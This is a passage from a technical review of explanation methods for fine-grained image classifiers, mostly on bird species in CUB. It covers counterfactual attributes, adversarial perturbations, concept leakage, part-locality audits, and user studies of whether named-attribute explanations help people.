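Rather than changing an attribute directly, Gulshad and Smeulders (2020), in *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples*, perturb the photograph until the classifier changes its answer, then look at which predicted attributes changed with it. In their example, the answer changes from Cardinal to Pine Grosbeak, and the predicted attributes change from "crested head" and "red beak" to "plain head" and "black beak".

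The disturbance is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to many pixels that a program computes in order to mislead the classifier:

$$x^{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon \left\{ x^i + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla \mathcal{L}(x^i, y) \right) \right\}$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's error for the correct class $y$. Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in whichever direction increases the error, and clipping keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. When $\epsilon$ is 0.01, presumably 1 per cent of the range from dark to bright, a person would hardly notice the change, but it reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-152 classifier on CUB from 81 to 31 per cent.

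The Cardinal in the perturbed image still has a red beak. Only the attribute predictor's output has changed, and the predictor uses the same network features that the perturbation was designed to disrupt. It was also trained on one list of attributes per species, so when the features shift towards another species, it will tend to predict that species' attributes. "Black beak" may therefore be a consequence of the new classification rather than its cause.

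When Gulshad and Smeulders used a second program to locate the new attributes in the photographs, it either couldn't find them or marked the wrong place, as with a "black tail" that the bird didn't have. They take this as a sign that the attributes now describe the other class. That is true, but the explanation also no longer describes the picture.

Their accuracy figures raise another doubt. They also classified the birds by matching the predicted attributes to each species' list, and the accuracy of this second classifier fell by only about 20 points, from 76.9 per cent, on the perturbed CUB photographs. For at least a quarter of the photographs, the predicted attributes must still have matched the right species best after the main classifier had switched to a wrong one. The researchers take the smaller drop to mean that many attributes have to change to turn one species into a similar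 one. It also suggests that the main classifier's decision can change without a matching change in the attributes.

### Whether attribute detectors notice a real change

In the opposite failure, the picture changes but the predicted attributes stay the same. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 38,400 generated pictures of 33 CUB species, each with one attribute replaced, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown.

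An image generator asked for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown often produces an ordinary Blue Jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generate two pictures at once from the same random noise, one of this yellow-crowned jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. Early in the process, the program averages the two pictures wherever they are similar, which carries the yellow crown over to the jay. It then gradually lets the pictures diverge and discards the second one.

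For each combination of species and attribute, they made 500 pictures and kept the 50 that a question-answering model scored as most likely to show the new attribute. Human checkers then removed attributes and combinations that looked wrong or had changed too much besides the intended attribute. By the checkers' judgement, 98.9 per cent of the remaining labels are correct.

People who had to choose the attribute they saw picked the new one 94.0 per cent of the time. Concept bottleneck models did far worse. The jointly trained model of Koh and colleagues predicted 96.9 per cent of attributes correctly on CUB's own test photographs, but it detected the new attribute in only 34.3 per cent of the altered birds and still predicted the old one in 46 per cent. For the Blue Jay with the yellow crown, a bottleneck model predicted exactly the attributes of a normal Blue Jay.

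The best concept model detected 45.7 per cent of the new attributes, below the 50 per cent expected from random yes-or-no answers, although some of the models output "no" most of the time. Models like CLIP had to choose one option from a group, such as all the crown colours, where guessing would be right 9.3 per cent of the time. The best of them reached 46.8 per cent, compared with 92.4 per cent for people.

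These results strengthen the suspicion that detectors trained on CUB's cleaned labels predict what is typical of the species. They don't show which attributes a bird classifier uses, but the pictures could help test this. Each species appears with about 23 different replacements, so one could run the classifier on all the pictures and compare how far each replacement lowers the species' score. The less important replacements would act as controls. The comparison would have to use averages, because there is no matching "before" picture for each bird. It would also cover only species that the generator draws well, because the selection kept only those that an existing classifier recognised in every trial picture.

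### Which attributes are enough

Changing one attribute at a time can miss a cause when several attributes could each support the classifier's decision. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) therefore look for sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a set that keeps the decision the same even if the program erases all other concepts. A contrastive explanation is a set that changes the decision when erased. Each set must be minimal, meaning that it no longer meets its definition if any concept is left out.

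Suppose a classifier adds 3 to the Sacred Kingfisher's lead for a black bill, 2 for a blue-green head and 2 for a small bill, and always subtracts 2.5. It predicts "Sacred Kingfisher" if the lead is above zero.

| Attributes kept | Lead | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 4.5 | Sacred |
| black bill, blue-green head | 2.5 | Sacred |
| black bill, small bill | 2.5 | Sacred |
| blue-green head, small bill | 1.5 | Sacred |
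| black bill | 0.5 | Sacred |
| blue-green head | −0.5 | Stork-billed |
| small bill | −0.5 | Stork-billed |
| none | −2.5 | Stork-billed |

The black bill is enough by itself to give the answer, so it is one abductive explanation. The blue-green head and the small bill together are another. The answer stays the same when any one attribute is erased, even the black bill, which contributes most. Erasing the black bill along with either the blue-green head or the small bill does change the answer, so those two pairs are the contrastive explanations. Repainting the bill and checking only for a new answer would wrongly suggest that bill colour has no effect, even though the lead would fall from 4.5 to 1.5.

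Canizales and colleagues erase concepts from the network's features and leave the photograph alone. They convert the features to CLIP's format, where the text encoder supplies a vector for any word, and convert them back after the edit. One of their three erasure methods computes

$$r = z - C G^{+} (C^\top z - t), \qquad G = C^\top C$$

where $z$ holds the original features and $r$ the edited ones, the columns of $C$ are the concept vectors, and $G^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $G$, a stand-in for the inverse when $G$ has none. The list $t$ contains the desired strength of each concept, which is 0 for those to erase and the current strength for the rest. The result is the smallest change to the features that achieves these strengths.

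With 150 to 300 concepts, there are too many sets to try them all, so the searches stop at a time limit or a maximum size. Short explanations still covered many images. For trucks that a ResNet-18 had misclassified, erasing "taxi" changed the answer in 55 per cent of cases, "van" in 65 per cent and "civic", presumably the car model, in 75 per cent. For each of the four image groups in the main results, five or fewer explanations covered every image under at least one erasure method.

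However, the words in an explanation depend on the erasure method. For correctly classified cars, the most common explanations with one method were "taxi" and the absence of "flight". With another, they were "civic" and a combination of "wheel" with the absence of "barrier". Erasure can also be incomplete. After the program erased "horns" from a ResNet-18's features, the response of a separately trained horn detector fell only from 0.65 to 0.42.

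The searches also assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original answer. This holds in the table because every attribute favours the Sacred Kingfisher. If the bird also had an attribute that lowered the lead by 1, keeping it along with the black bill would give a lead of −0.5, and the black bill would no longer be enough. Canizales and colleagues checked the assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts to sets that had seemed sufficient. The answer stayed the same in 99 per cent of checks for one group of images but in only 53 per cent for another. A set described as enough is therefore often enough only in the one case tested, with everything else erased. The minimal contrastive sets don't depend on this assumption.

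As with cell swapping, the edited features may not correspond to any possible photograph. The vocabulary consists of general words from image captions, so explaining bird classifications would require vectors for attributes of parts. "Black bill" and "small bill" might be hard to erase separately. Editing photographs could test the result. If the method identifies the black bill and the blue-green head as a contrastive pair, repainting both should change the classifier's answer, while repainting two unimportant parts to the same extent should not.

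## Testing whether the evidence came from the named part

Repainting a bird's bill can show that a classifier responds to the bill's colour, but not that the features found at the bill describe the bill. Every part name in an explanation depends on the assumption that the features of a cell lying over a part describe that part, which Aniraj and colleagues (2026) call the locality assumption. If it fails, an explanation can highlight and name the bill while its evidence comes from the legs.

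Wide receptive fields in convolutional networks and attention in vision transformers both break this assumption, because they let information from one part of the bird reach the features at another. Training does little to keep the parts separate. If certain beak colours go with certain leg colours, information about the legs helps to identify the species, and it helps just as much when it is in a beak cell.

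Researchers use "leakage" for both this problem and a related one. In work on concept bottleneck models, which compute the class from named attributes, it usually means that an attribute's score carries extra information about the class or about other attributes. A score for "red beak" could encode the species in this way even if it came entirely from beak pixels, so testing where the evidence came from wouldn't reveal this kind of leakage.

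### Early tests on bottleneck models

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used heat maps to trace attribute predictions on CUB back to the pixels. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three methods they tried. They add that such methods may not suit bottleneck models. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that one model had similar maps for brown upperparts, a striped breast and a bill shorter than the head. A model could also predict bill length when no bill was visible.

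The labels may be part of the problem. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) compared two ways of labelling chest X-rays. Models used clearly different regions for different attributes when each X-ray had its own labels, but the maps for all attributes were nearly identical when every X-ray in a class had the same labels. CUB's cleaned labels are also shared within each class, and Vandenhende and colleagues trained their attribute detectors on them.

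*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turns such checks into a score from 0 to 1, based on the image region a model uses to predict each attribute. The method first crops and resizes the objects, because the regions of different attributes are easy to confuse when a bird is small. But the score is based on heat maps, so it has the same weaknesses they do.

A more direct test is to cover a part and see how the prediction changes. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did this with convolutional bottleneck models in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024). On CUB, they covered the area around a part's keypoint, up to 30 per cent of the image width away, except for pixels closer to another part. Covering an attribute's own part changed its predicted probability by 0.113 on average, barely more than the 0.107 change from covering an unrelated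 part. Black and average-coloured patches gave similar results.

In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour after the tail had disappeared. Raman and colleagues suspect that the model predicts the colour from the rest of the bird, perhaps because some CUB photographs don't show the tail but still have a label for it. They also prove that if attributes are strongly correlated, a detector for one of them can be accurate while using only the others.

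Their artificial pictures show how much correlation matters. Each position held a square or a triangle, independently of the others. Covering the relevant shape changed the prediction by 0.500, while covering another changed it by only 0.052. Even so, a search for the most damaging changes elsewhere in the picture could almost completely reverse a seven-layer network's predictions. Deeper convolutional networks were more vulnerable, even when the receptive field stayed the same size. A wide receptive field makes leakage possible but doesn't determine how much occurs.

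### Part specificity

Aniraj and colleagues measure how much better the right part predicts an attribute than the wrong parts do. They use a part-discovery network to divide each bird into parts, train a linear detector on the features of each part, and test all the detectors on the attributes of every body part. For a body part $g$, such as the head, part specificity is

$$\mathrm{PS}_g = \frac{1}{|K_g^+|} \sum_{k \in K_g^+} \mathrm{mAP}_g^k - \frac{1}{|K_g^-|} \sum_{k \in K_g^-} \mathrm{mAP}_g^k$$

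Here $K_g^+$ contains the discovered parts that match the head, and $K_g^-$ contains the others. $\mathrm{mAP}_g^k$ is the mean average precision, from 0 to 1, of predicting head attributes from the features of part $k$. The overall score is the average over all body parts.

The score is calculated in two ways. Late masking, which most part-based explanations use, passes the whole photograph through the network and then averages the features of the patches that belong to a part. Early masking blocks attention between the parts in every layer, so information from the head, for example, cannot reach the features of the wing.

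Suppose that with late masking, head features predict head attributes with a precision of 0.40, while wing and belly features each predict them with a precision of 0.38. Part specificity for the head is the difference, 0.02. With early masking, the precision might be 0.38 for head features and 0.31 for the other two, which raises part specificity to 0.07. It rises because the wing and belly features now contain less information from the head, even though head features predict head attributes no better than before.

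The table shows the results for four pretrained transformers on CUB and on CelebA, the collection of celebrity faces.

| Network | CUB, late | CUB, early | CelebA, late | CelebA, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

Even early masking gives a low score on CUB, because the attributes of a bird's different parts are correlated. A black wing makes a black head more likely, whereas wearing a hat has little to do with smiling. A distinctive wing may even be enough to identify the species, and with it the usual colour of the crown. A detector that uses only the wing can therefore predict head attributes fairly well without any leakage.

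The evidence of leakage is therefore the gap between the late-masking and early-masking scores rather than a low score alone, since the true correlations are the same under both kinds of masking. With DINOv3, the late-masking score is about a quarter of the early-masking score on CUB and about a seventh on CelebA. The gap for MAE on CUB is much smaller, so the amount of leakage seems to depend on the network as well as on the birds. Networks designed to keep features local didn't solve the problem, and the best of them on CUB, SelfPatch, scored 0.047 with late masking.

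### Chest X-rays and the cost of separation

Leakage matters more in medicine, where a model might detect a collapsed lung from the drain that doctors inserted to treat it. Aniraj and colleagues needed a different measure for such findings because they aren't tied to a fixed part. They took the part that most strongly predicted each finding and checked whether it overlapped the area radiologists had outlined.

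RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, passed this check in 53 per cent of cases on average with late masking and 62 per cent with early masking. Even a slight overlap between the most predictive part and the finding counts as a pass, so with late masking the two didn't overlap at all in nearly half the cases.

Their remedy is a two-stage network. The first stage finds the parts using the whole image, and the second processes each part separately and predicts the attributes from it. With the stages trained together, the overlap was 76 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for a one-stage network. The separation has to be strict, since a version with soft boundaries, which let through a little of the other parts, reached only 28 per cent.

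The second stage reduces the speed from 310 to 143 images a second. It can also reduce accuracy. On CUB, mean average precision for attributes fell only slightly, from 34.7 to 34.2 out of 100, but on CelebA it fell from 72.0 to 63.5. On the X-rays, a measure of how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones fell from 87.6 to 81.0 out of 100.

Adding the two stages' scores made the predictions slightly more accurate than the one-stage network's on all three collections. Aniraj and colleagues conclude that users don't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. That conclusion seems too generous, because the first stage's scores contain the leakage that the second stage was built to remove. An explanation of the combined score would have to report separately how much of it came from the first stage.

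### The isolation audit

Part specificity describes a network's features but not how much a classifier's decisions depend on leakage. Tomczyk and colleagues test that dependence with an isolation audit. They take a trained transformer that explains its decisions through regions and run it on each region separately, with the patches of all other regions removed. The classifier then combines the regions' evidence as usual. If the evidence came from those regions, the accuracy should hardly change.

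Most classifiers in the table compare regions of a photograph with prototypes, which are typical parts learned in training. The last column shows their accuracy on CUB after the researchers retrained the final layers on isolated regions.

| Classifier | Normal accuracy | Regions alone | Regions alone, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Non-parametric prototypes | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |
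| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| Sum-of-Parts | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

The first five lose between 33 and 82 percentage points. Sum-of-Parts, which already processes its regions separately, loses only 5. However, its regions overlap almost completely, so they provide little information about separate parts of the bird.

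Removing patches doesn't itself cause the loss of accuracy, since most of the classifiers kept their normal accuracy when Tomczyk and colleagues treated the whole image as one isolated region. But a network trained on whole birds may also do badly on fragments because it has never processed any. They therefore warn against reading the loss as the share of the decision that leaks. For example, PDiscoFormer loses 33 points at first, but after retraining, its separate parts are almost enough to match its normal accuracy.

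Two further measures work with edited pixels. Let $E_n$ be the evidence that the classifier credits to region $n$ in the whole photograph. Let $A_n$ be the evidence it credits to that region when everything else is filled in, and $M_n$ the evidence when only that region is filled in. Then

$$\text{conflation} = \frac{\sum_n |A_n - E_n|}{\sum_n |E_n|}, \qquad \text{retained evidence} = \frac{\sum_n |M_n|}{\sum_n |E_n|}$$

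The first measure, cross-part conflation, is how much a part's evidence changes when the other parts disappear. The second is how much evidence a part keeps when its own pixels disappear. Both should be close to zero. The table gives a worked example for an invented bird with three parts.

| | Beak | Wing | Belly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the whole photograph | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
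| Evidence with only this part left | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Evidence with only this part filled in | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 8.5 |

Removing the other parts changes the evidence by 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, so cross-part conflation is 2.0 / 10.0, or 20 per cent. Retained evidence is 8.5 / 10.0, or 85 per cent. The two percentages can total more than 100 because different parts may carry the same information. Here the beak alone supplies most of its evidence, but the rest of the bird can also supply nearly all of it.

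For the five prototype and part classifiers, average conflation on 200 CUB photographs ranged from 8 to 52 per cent, depending on the classifier and the fill. In the paper's illustrated examples, existing models still assigned a masked part 75 to 95 per cent of its original evidence. Averaged over the 200 photographs, this share ranged from 62 to 108 per cent. The highest average was for PDiscoFormer with blurred parts, to which it assigned more evidence on average than to the originals.

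A part could also keep most of its evidence after masking without any leakage, if its score stayed about the same whatever the picture showed. Tomczyk and colleagues make this explanation less likely by comparing two versions of their classifier with the same parts and prototypes. When a part was filled with the average colour, it kept 86.0 per cent of its evidence with ordinary attention and 5.9 per cent with separate processing. The 5.9 per cent can only have come from the coloured patch itself.

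### A score that adds up over parts and pairs

The separated version is the transformer that Tomczyk and colleagues used for the part swaps described earlier. It divides a bird into up to six parts and compares each with a prototype for the class. Some evidence depends on two parts together, so it also scores each pair, using only the pixels of those two parts. The class score is the sum

$$S_c = \sum_k z_c^{(k)} + \sum_{(u,v)} z_c^{(uv)}$$

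where $z_c^{(k)}$ is the contribution of part $k$ and $z_c^{(uv)}$ that of the pair $u$ and $v$. The difference between two class scores is a sum of the same kind. For the invented bird, suppose the predicted species leads another by 2.0:

| Term | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|
| Beak | 1.2 |
| Wing | 0.3 |
| Belly | −0.2 |
| Beak and wing | 0.4 |
| Beak and belly | 0.1 |
| Wing and belly | 0.2 |

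The explanation gives each part a single number by splitting every pair's contribution equally between its two parts. The beak gets 1.2 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 1.45, the wing gets 0.6 and the belly gets −0.05, which again add up to 2.0.

These numbers only approximate the effect of removing a part. Removing the beak eliminates its own term and two of the three pairs. Because the classifier averages over the pairs, the remaining pair now counts three times as much, and its contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The lead becomes 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.7, so removing the beak reduces the lead by 1.3. A reader can calculate this from the table because removing one part does not change the others. In tests on CUB, the ranking of parts by their stated contributions had a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking by the actual effect of removal, compared with 0.34 for the best existing classifier.

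The guarantee is incomplete because the program that divides the bird into parts still uses the whole image. If it redraws the parts after each edit, the correlation falls from 0.93 to 0.62. For the version with ordinary attention, it falls from 0.37 to 0.06. However, the outlines don't seem to reveal the species. When the researchers filled all the parts with the average colour but kept their shapes, the separated version identified 0.7 per cent of the birds from its part scores, close to the 0.5 per cent expected by chance. The version with ordinary attention still identified 37.5 per cent.

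A part's weight also depends on how much of the bird it covers, so a small part such as a beak would count for little on its own, however distinctive it was.

### The dispute over whether leakage is harmful

Margeloiu and colleagues tested bottleneck models for leakage by training them to grade arthritis from knee X-rays through a single named attribute. Given the attribute's true value, a model made an average error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the attribute. When a model learned the attribute and the grade together, called joint training, the error was only 0.44 to 0.50. The jointly trained model's score for the attribute must have contained information beyond the attribute itself.

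Park tests whether a bottleneck model leaks by shuffling its concepts. A model that depends on their meaning should then do no better than chance. Park's own model showed no sign of leakage, but a model whose concepts came from CLIP scores leaked strongly.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary. Attribute lists are rarely complete, and a model that uses only the listed attributes can't distinguish classes that share them. With only 22 of CUB's attributes, a model without leakage identified 47.6 per cent of the birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3 per cent and predicted the 22 attributes almost as well.

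Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the unnamed values contain whatever the attributes leave out about the class, and the information about each attribute stays in the value that a user would correct. To encourage this, training also penalises errors that remain after a simulated user has corrected all the attributes. With this penalty, the leaky model responded well to corrections. For each species, about 4.3 of its five largest weights matched those of the model without leakage, compared with 4.5 between two training runs of that model.

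This is a good reason to use such models, but a weaker reason to trust their explanations. Even if the five largest weights match, hundreds of smaller weights on unnamed values may decide the result. The gain of 26 percentage points shows that the unnamed values matter a lot. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage can't fully explain a class with an incomplete list either. This reply is fair as long as users learn how much the explanation leaves out.

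Verghese, Soelistyo, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that a correction can make predictions much worse even when the two conditions almost hold. In tests on CUB, they corrected sets of 50 attributes one at a time in random orders. In 91.2 per cent of these sequences, the model's average error rose above its starting level at some point, even though the model had been trained with the penalty for full correction. Adding a penalty for harmful single steps reduced that share to 51.4 per cent and left species accuracy almost unchanged, at about 78 per cent.

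None of this justifies using features that carry information from the wrong part. That problem and concept leakage can have different remedies. Raman and colleagues gave their models a direct path that bypassed the attributes, as others had done to reduce leakage, but this didn't make the detectors use information from the right place.

A classifier may reasonably use the rest of the bird to infer the colour of a hidden tail, just as a birdwatcher would guess it from the species. The accuracy that Aniraj and colleagues lost on faces and X-rays suggests that such context often helps. But an explanation is misleading if it presents an inferred "black tail" as something visible in the photograph.

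### What applies to the 2022 procedure

Aniraj and colleagues and Tomczyk and colleagues tested only vision transformers. The 2022 procedure used VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which are convolutional networks, so the figures for part specificity and isolated accuracy don't apply to them. The closest evidence is the masking test by Raman and colleagues, whose seven-layer bottleneck model identified 67.1 per cent of CUB's birds. ResNet-50 is much deeper, which may make leakage worse, but Raman and colleagues saw the effect of depth only in small networks on artificial pictures.

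The 2022 procedure also has its own weakness, because its attribute detectors were trained on averages over whole photographs. Even if a cell contained only beak information, an "orange beak" detector might respond to something it had learned from another part.

The isolation audit removes patches, which isn't possible in an ordinary convolutional network because it needs a complete grid. The measures of conflation and retained evidence would work because they require only edited pixels, but their results need more caution because the edges of a filled area can affect the cells around it.

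### Auditing a single explanation

Suppose the 2022 procedure swaps two beak cells and names "orange beak" as the difference. In the invented example used earlier to explain the scoring, the detector's response was 0.2 in the query cell and 0.9 in the distractor cell, a difference of 0.7. The following audit, which combines the tests above, checks whether that difference came from the beaks:

1. **Fix the regions.** Outline both beaks, and keep the outlines and the two cells unchanged throughout. Choose the result that would withdraw the name before running any test.
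2. **Mask the beaks.** Fill both, run the whole network again and read the same cells. If the responses are now 0.1 and 0.7, the difference is 0.6, and 86 per cent of the evidence remains.
3. **Keep only the beaks.** Fill everything else in both photographs and measure the difference again.
4. **Run two controls.** Mask an equally large area of another part, then fill both photographs completely. A difference that survives the second control doesn't come from either bird.
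5. **Compare fills.** Repeat the tests with the average colour, noise and blur.

The fill used to cover a part has to remove the attribute being tested. Blur leaves an orange beak orange, and a black patch would leave the Sacred Kingfisher's beak black. For an attribute such as "hooked", a patch that follows the beak's outline preserves the hooked shape, so the mask should extend beyond the beak, even if it covers some of the forehead. If suitable fills give very different results, the audit is inconclusive.

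One possible rule is to withdraw the name if more than half the evidence remains after masking with every suitable fill, or if masking another part reduces it just as much. No study has established the right limit. By the first half of this rule, most part names from the five prototype and part classifiers in the isolation audit would have to go, since even their lowest average for retained evidence was 62 per cent. Keeping only the beaks helps to interpret the result:

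| Beaks masked | Only beaks left | Likely source of the evidence | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence falls | Evidence remains | The beaks | Keep "beak" |
| Evidence remains | Evidence falls | Elsewhere in the photographs | Withdraw "beak" |
| Evidence remains | Evidence remains | The beaks and other places | Withdraw "beak" as the sole source |
| Evidence falls | Evidence falls | The beaks together with their surroundings | Name a larger region |

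An explanation whose part name has been removed can still show the two regions without words. It shouldn't just shorten "orange beak" to "orange", because the detector may have been responding to the species rather than to any colour.

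## Finding out whether the explanation helps people

Suppose the tests confirm that a classifier used the colour of a beak and that the evidence came from the beak. It still isn't clear that the words "orange beak" help anyone. When researchers call an explanation interpretable, they may mean that it helps people do any of four things:

- understand the words, so that they can find an orange beak in a photograph and agree on which beaks are orange
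- predict the classifier, for example how it will label a Sacred Kingfisher after someone repaints the bill
- learn the task, so that they can tell two kingfishers apart without the classifier
- decide better with the classifier's help, which includes noticing when its label is wrong

An explanation may help people with some tasks and not others. A faithful account of a classifier's mistake helps people predict its answers but teaches them nothing true about birds. People can also learn to tell two species apart from an explanation that points out a real difference between them, even if the classifier never used that difference.

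### Which explanations people prefer

Some studies measure only whether people find an explanation convincing. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues tested their decomposition into named concepts this way. They showed online workers two explanations of the same prediction by the same network, attributed to "Robot A" and "Robot B", and asked them to rate on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable. The decomposition showed up to four regions, each with a concept name. They compared it with two kinds of heat map and with Network Dissection, which names a network's individual features. For each network and pair of methods, at least 40 workers gave 200 ratings. On average, workers preferred the decomposition for every network tested.

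The workers' comments suggest they were judging the scene more than the network. One worker preferred the decomposition for a locker room because it "explains more items that are usually in a locker room". Workers had no way to check whether the network had used those items, so an invented list of plausible objects might have scored just as well.

In a second experiment, the two robots were different networks that gave the same label and used the same kind of explanation. After seeing a single photograph, workers tended to rate ResNet-50 as more reasonable than three weaker networks. The decomposition helped them do this better than one kind of heat map but only about as well as the other, Grad-CAM, so the names added little to what a good heat map already showed.

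Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound, and showed them mock-ups of four kinds of explanation: heat maps, similar photographs, lists of weighted attributes, and boxes that match parts of the bird to typical examples. Fourteen participants picked the boxes as a favourite. Many also liked the attributes, because birdwatchers identify birds the same way, but some found "long beak" and "white body" too general and wanted terms like "rump" and "wingbars". Some also found the numbers overwhelming.

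Kim and colleagues suggest combining image regions with words, so that a user could tap a box to read a short description such as "white stripes across the folded wing". Vandenhende and colleagues' 2022 procedure already produces roughly this combination. One participant in Kim and colleagues' interviews worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would harm people who are learning about birds, but interviews about mock-ups can't show whether that happens.

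### Recognising the words and predicting the classifier

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how well people could use an explanation. They gave 125 online workers photographs of scenes and asked them to tick the named concepts they could see. The page turned the ticks into a score for each of four classes, and workers then guessed which class the network had predicted. One group saw example photographs instead of concepts.

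| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example photographs | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

For the concept groups, the prediction figures show how often the highest-scoring class matched the network's answer. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The test used only photographs for which the correct ticks lead to the network's answer, so every wrong prediction in these groups came from errors in recognising concepts. People's ticks still led to the wrong class about a third of the time. People shown example photographs instead predicted the network's answer nearly as often and took less time.

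Workers also chose how long they wanted an explanation to be, after seeing how often explanations of each length matched the network. Eighty-two per cent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 per cent chose 64, so Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an upper limit of 32. That may be too high if people have to check every concept, since the largest drop in recognition came between 8 and 16. An explanation that names one attribute is well within the limit, but one that lists all 112 cleaned CUB attributes from a bottleneck model far exceeds it.

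The same paper questions whether networks use such concepts at all. If "orange beak" is harder for a network to learn than the species, the network probably doesn't recognise the species by first recognising an orange beak. On a measure of precision that runs from 0 to 100, the median score was 2.3 for CUB's attributes and 65.9 for its species. The pattern also appeared in explanations from Zhou and colleagues' decomposition. "Bathroom" scored 43.3, while the five concepts used to explain it scored between 9.6 (screen door) and 39.9 (toilet).

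The method accounts for part of the gap for birds. The species scores come from a network trained to recognise species, while the attribute scores come from linear detectors on the features of a general ImageNet network. The measure also treats every attribute as if it were as rare as a single species, which lowers the scores of common attributes. Training the species and attribute detectors on the same features would make the comparison fairer. Still, the result is a good reason to check how well a network can detect an attribute before using that attribute in an explanation.

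People may also understand a word without knowing what the detector behind it responds to. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained detectors for the same 32 concepts on two collections of photographs. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, although the detectors worked reasonably well on their own collections. An explanation that mentions a "box" may therefore depend on which photographs were used to train the box detector.

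*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) used artificial images to test whether explanations without names help people identify the attributes that matter to a model. Participants struggled to interpret concepts that a program had discovered. Neither these concepts nor generated counterfactual images helped significantly more than a simple baseline that used only the model's outputs. A study of named attributes should therefore include a similarly simple baseline.

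### Teaching people to tell species apart

To find out whether better regions teach people more, Vandenhende and colleagues hired 25 online workers and tested them on 155 pairs of CUB species. Each pair involved three steps:

1. Workers saw ten photographs and could label each bird "class A", "class B" or "don't know". Everyone chose "don't know" for all of them.
2. They studied ten pairs of training photographs, one of each species. Only the regions selected by the first swap were sharp, and the rest was blurred.
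3. They labelled the ten original photographs again, this time without the "don't know" option.

The letters replaced species names because a name like "Red-headed Woodpecker" reveals the answer. All three methods explained the same VGG-16 classifier's decisions on the same photographs, using one distractor each.

| Source of the regions | Random photographs | Photographs chosen to magnify the difference |
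|---|---|---|
| Wang and Vasconcelos (SCOUT) | 77.4% | 62.8% |
| Goyal and colleagues | 76.7% | 64.3% |
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 80.5% | 82.1% |

The last column uses photographs for which the new method matched parts better than the other two did. It shows that people learn poorly from mismatched regions, but the selection favours the new method. The first column therefore better reflects its usual advantage of about three to four percentage points.

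Even that advantage is somewhat uncertain. If one worker did each task, each method's score is based on 1,550 answers. If those answers were all independent, the gap between 80.5 and 77.4 per cent would be about twice its standard error. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because one person's ten answers about the same pair tend to be right or wrong together.

The workers saw no attribute words, so this experiment doesn't test the vocabulary, which was only checked automatically against CUB's labels. The experiment also had no group that studied whole, unblurred photographs. Such a group might have learned more than any of the others, since people are quite good at spotting differences between birds on their own.

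### Deciding with the classifier's help

The best evidence on named attributes comes from two experiments that Bogani and colleagues ran in 2026. In one, 342 people each classified ten photographs as Le Conte's or Savannah Sparrows. They worked without help, with a bottleneck model's label, with the label and six named attributes, or with the label and attributes they could edit to see whether the label changed. The model was right about eight of the ten birds. In the other experiment, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent under the same four conditions.

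| Support | Sparrows, all | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong | Emails, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 70% | 76% |
| Label | 79% | 85% | about 55% | 81% |
| Label and attributes | 82% | 90% | about 50% | 83% |
| Label and editable attributes | 83% | 89% | 60% | 83% |

The approximate figures follow from the other two sparrow columns. On the sparrows, both groups with attributes did significantly better than people without support, while the group with only the label did not. However, neither attribute group did significantly better than the label group. Support mainly helped when the model was right. When the model was wrong, people with support seem to have done worse than those working alone, although these differences weren't statistically significant.

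The advantage over the label alone became significant only after the researchers excluded the 30 of 86 people with editable attributes who never edited any. This raised the group's accuracy to 86 per cent, just enough for significance (p = 0.049). But people who try out the controls may simply be more careful, and the label group had no controls that could have identified its less careful members. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it can't be the whole explanation because the same exclusion made no comparable difference for emails. This argument is weak, since care may help more with unfamiliar birds than with emails.

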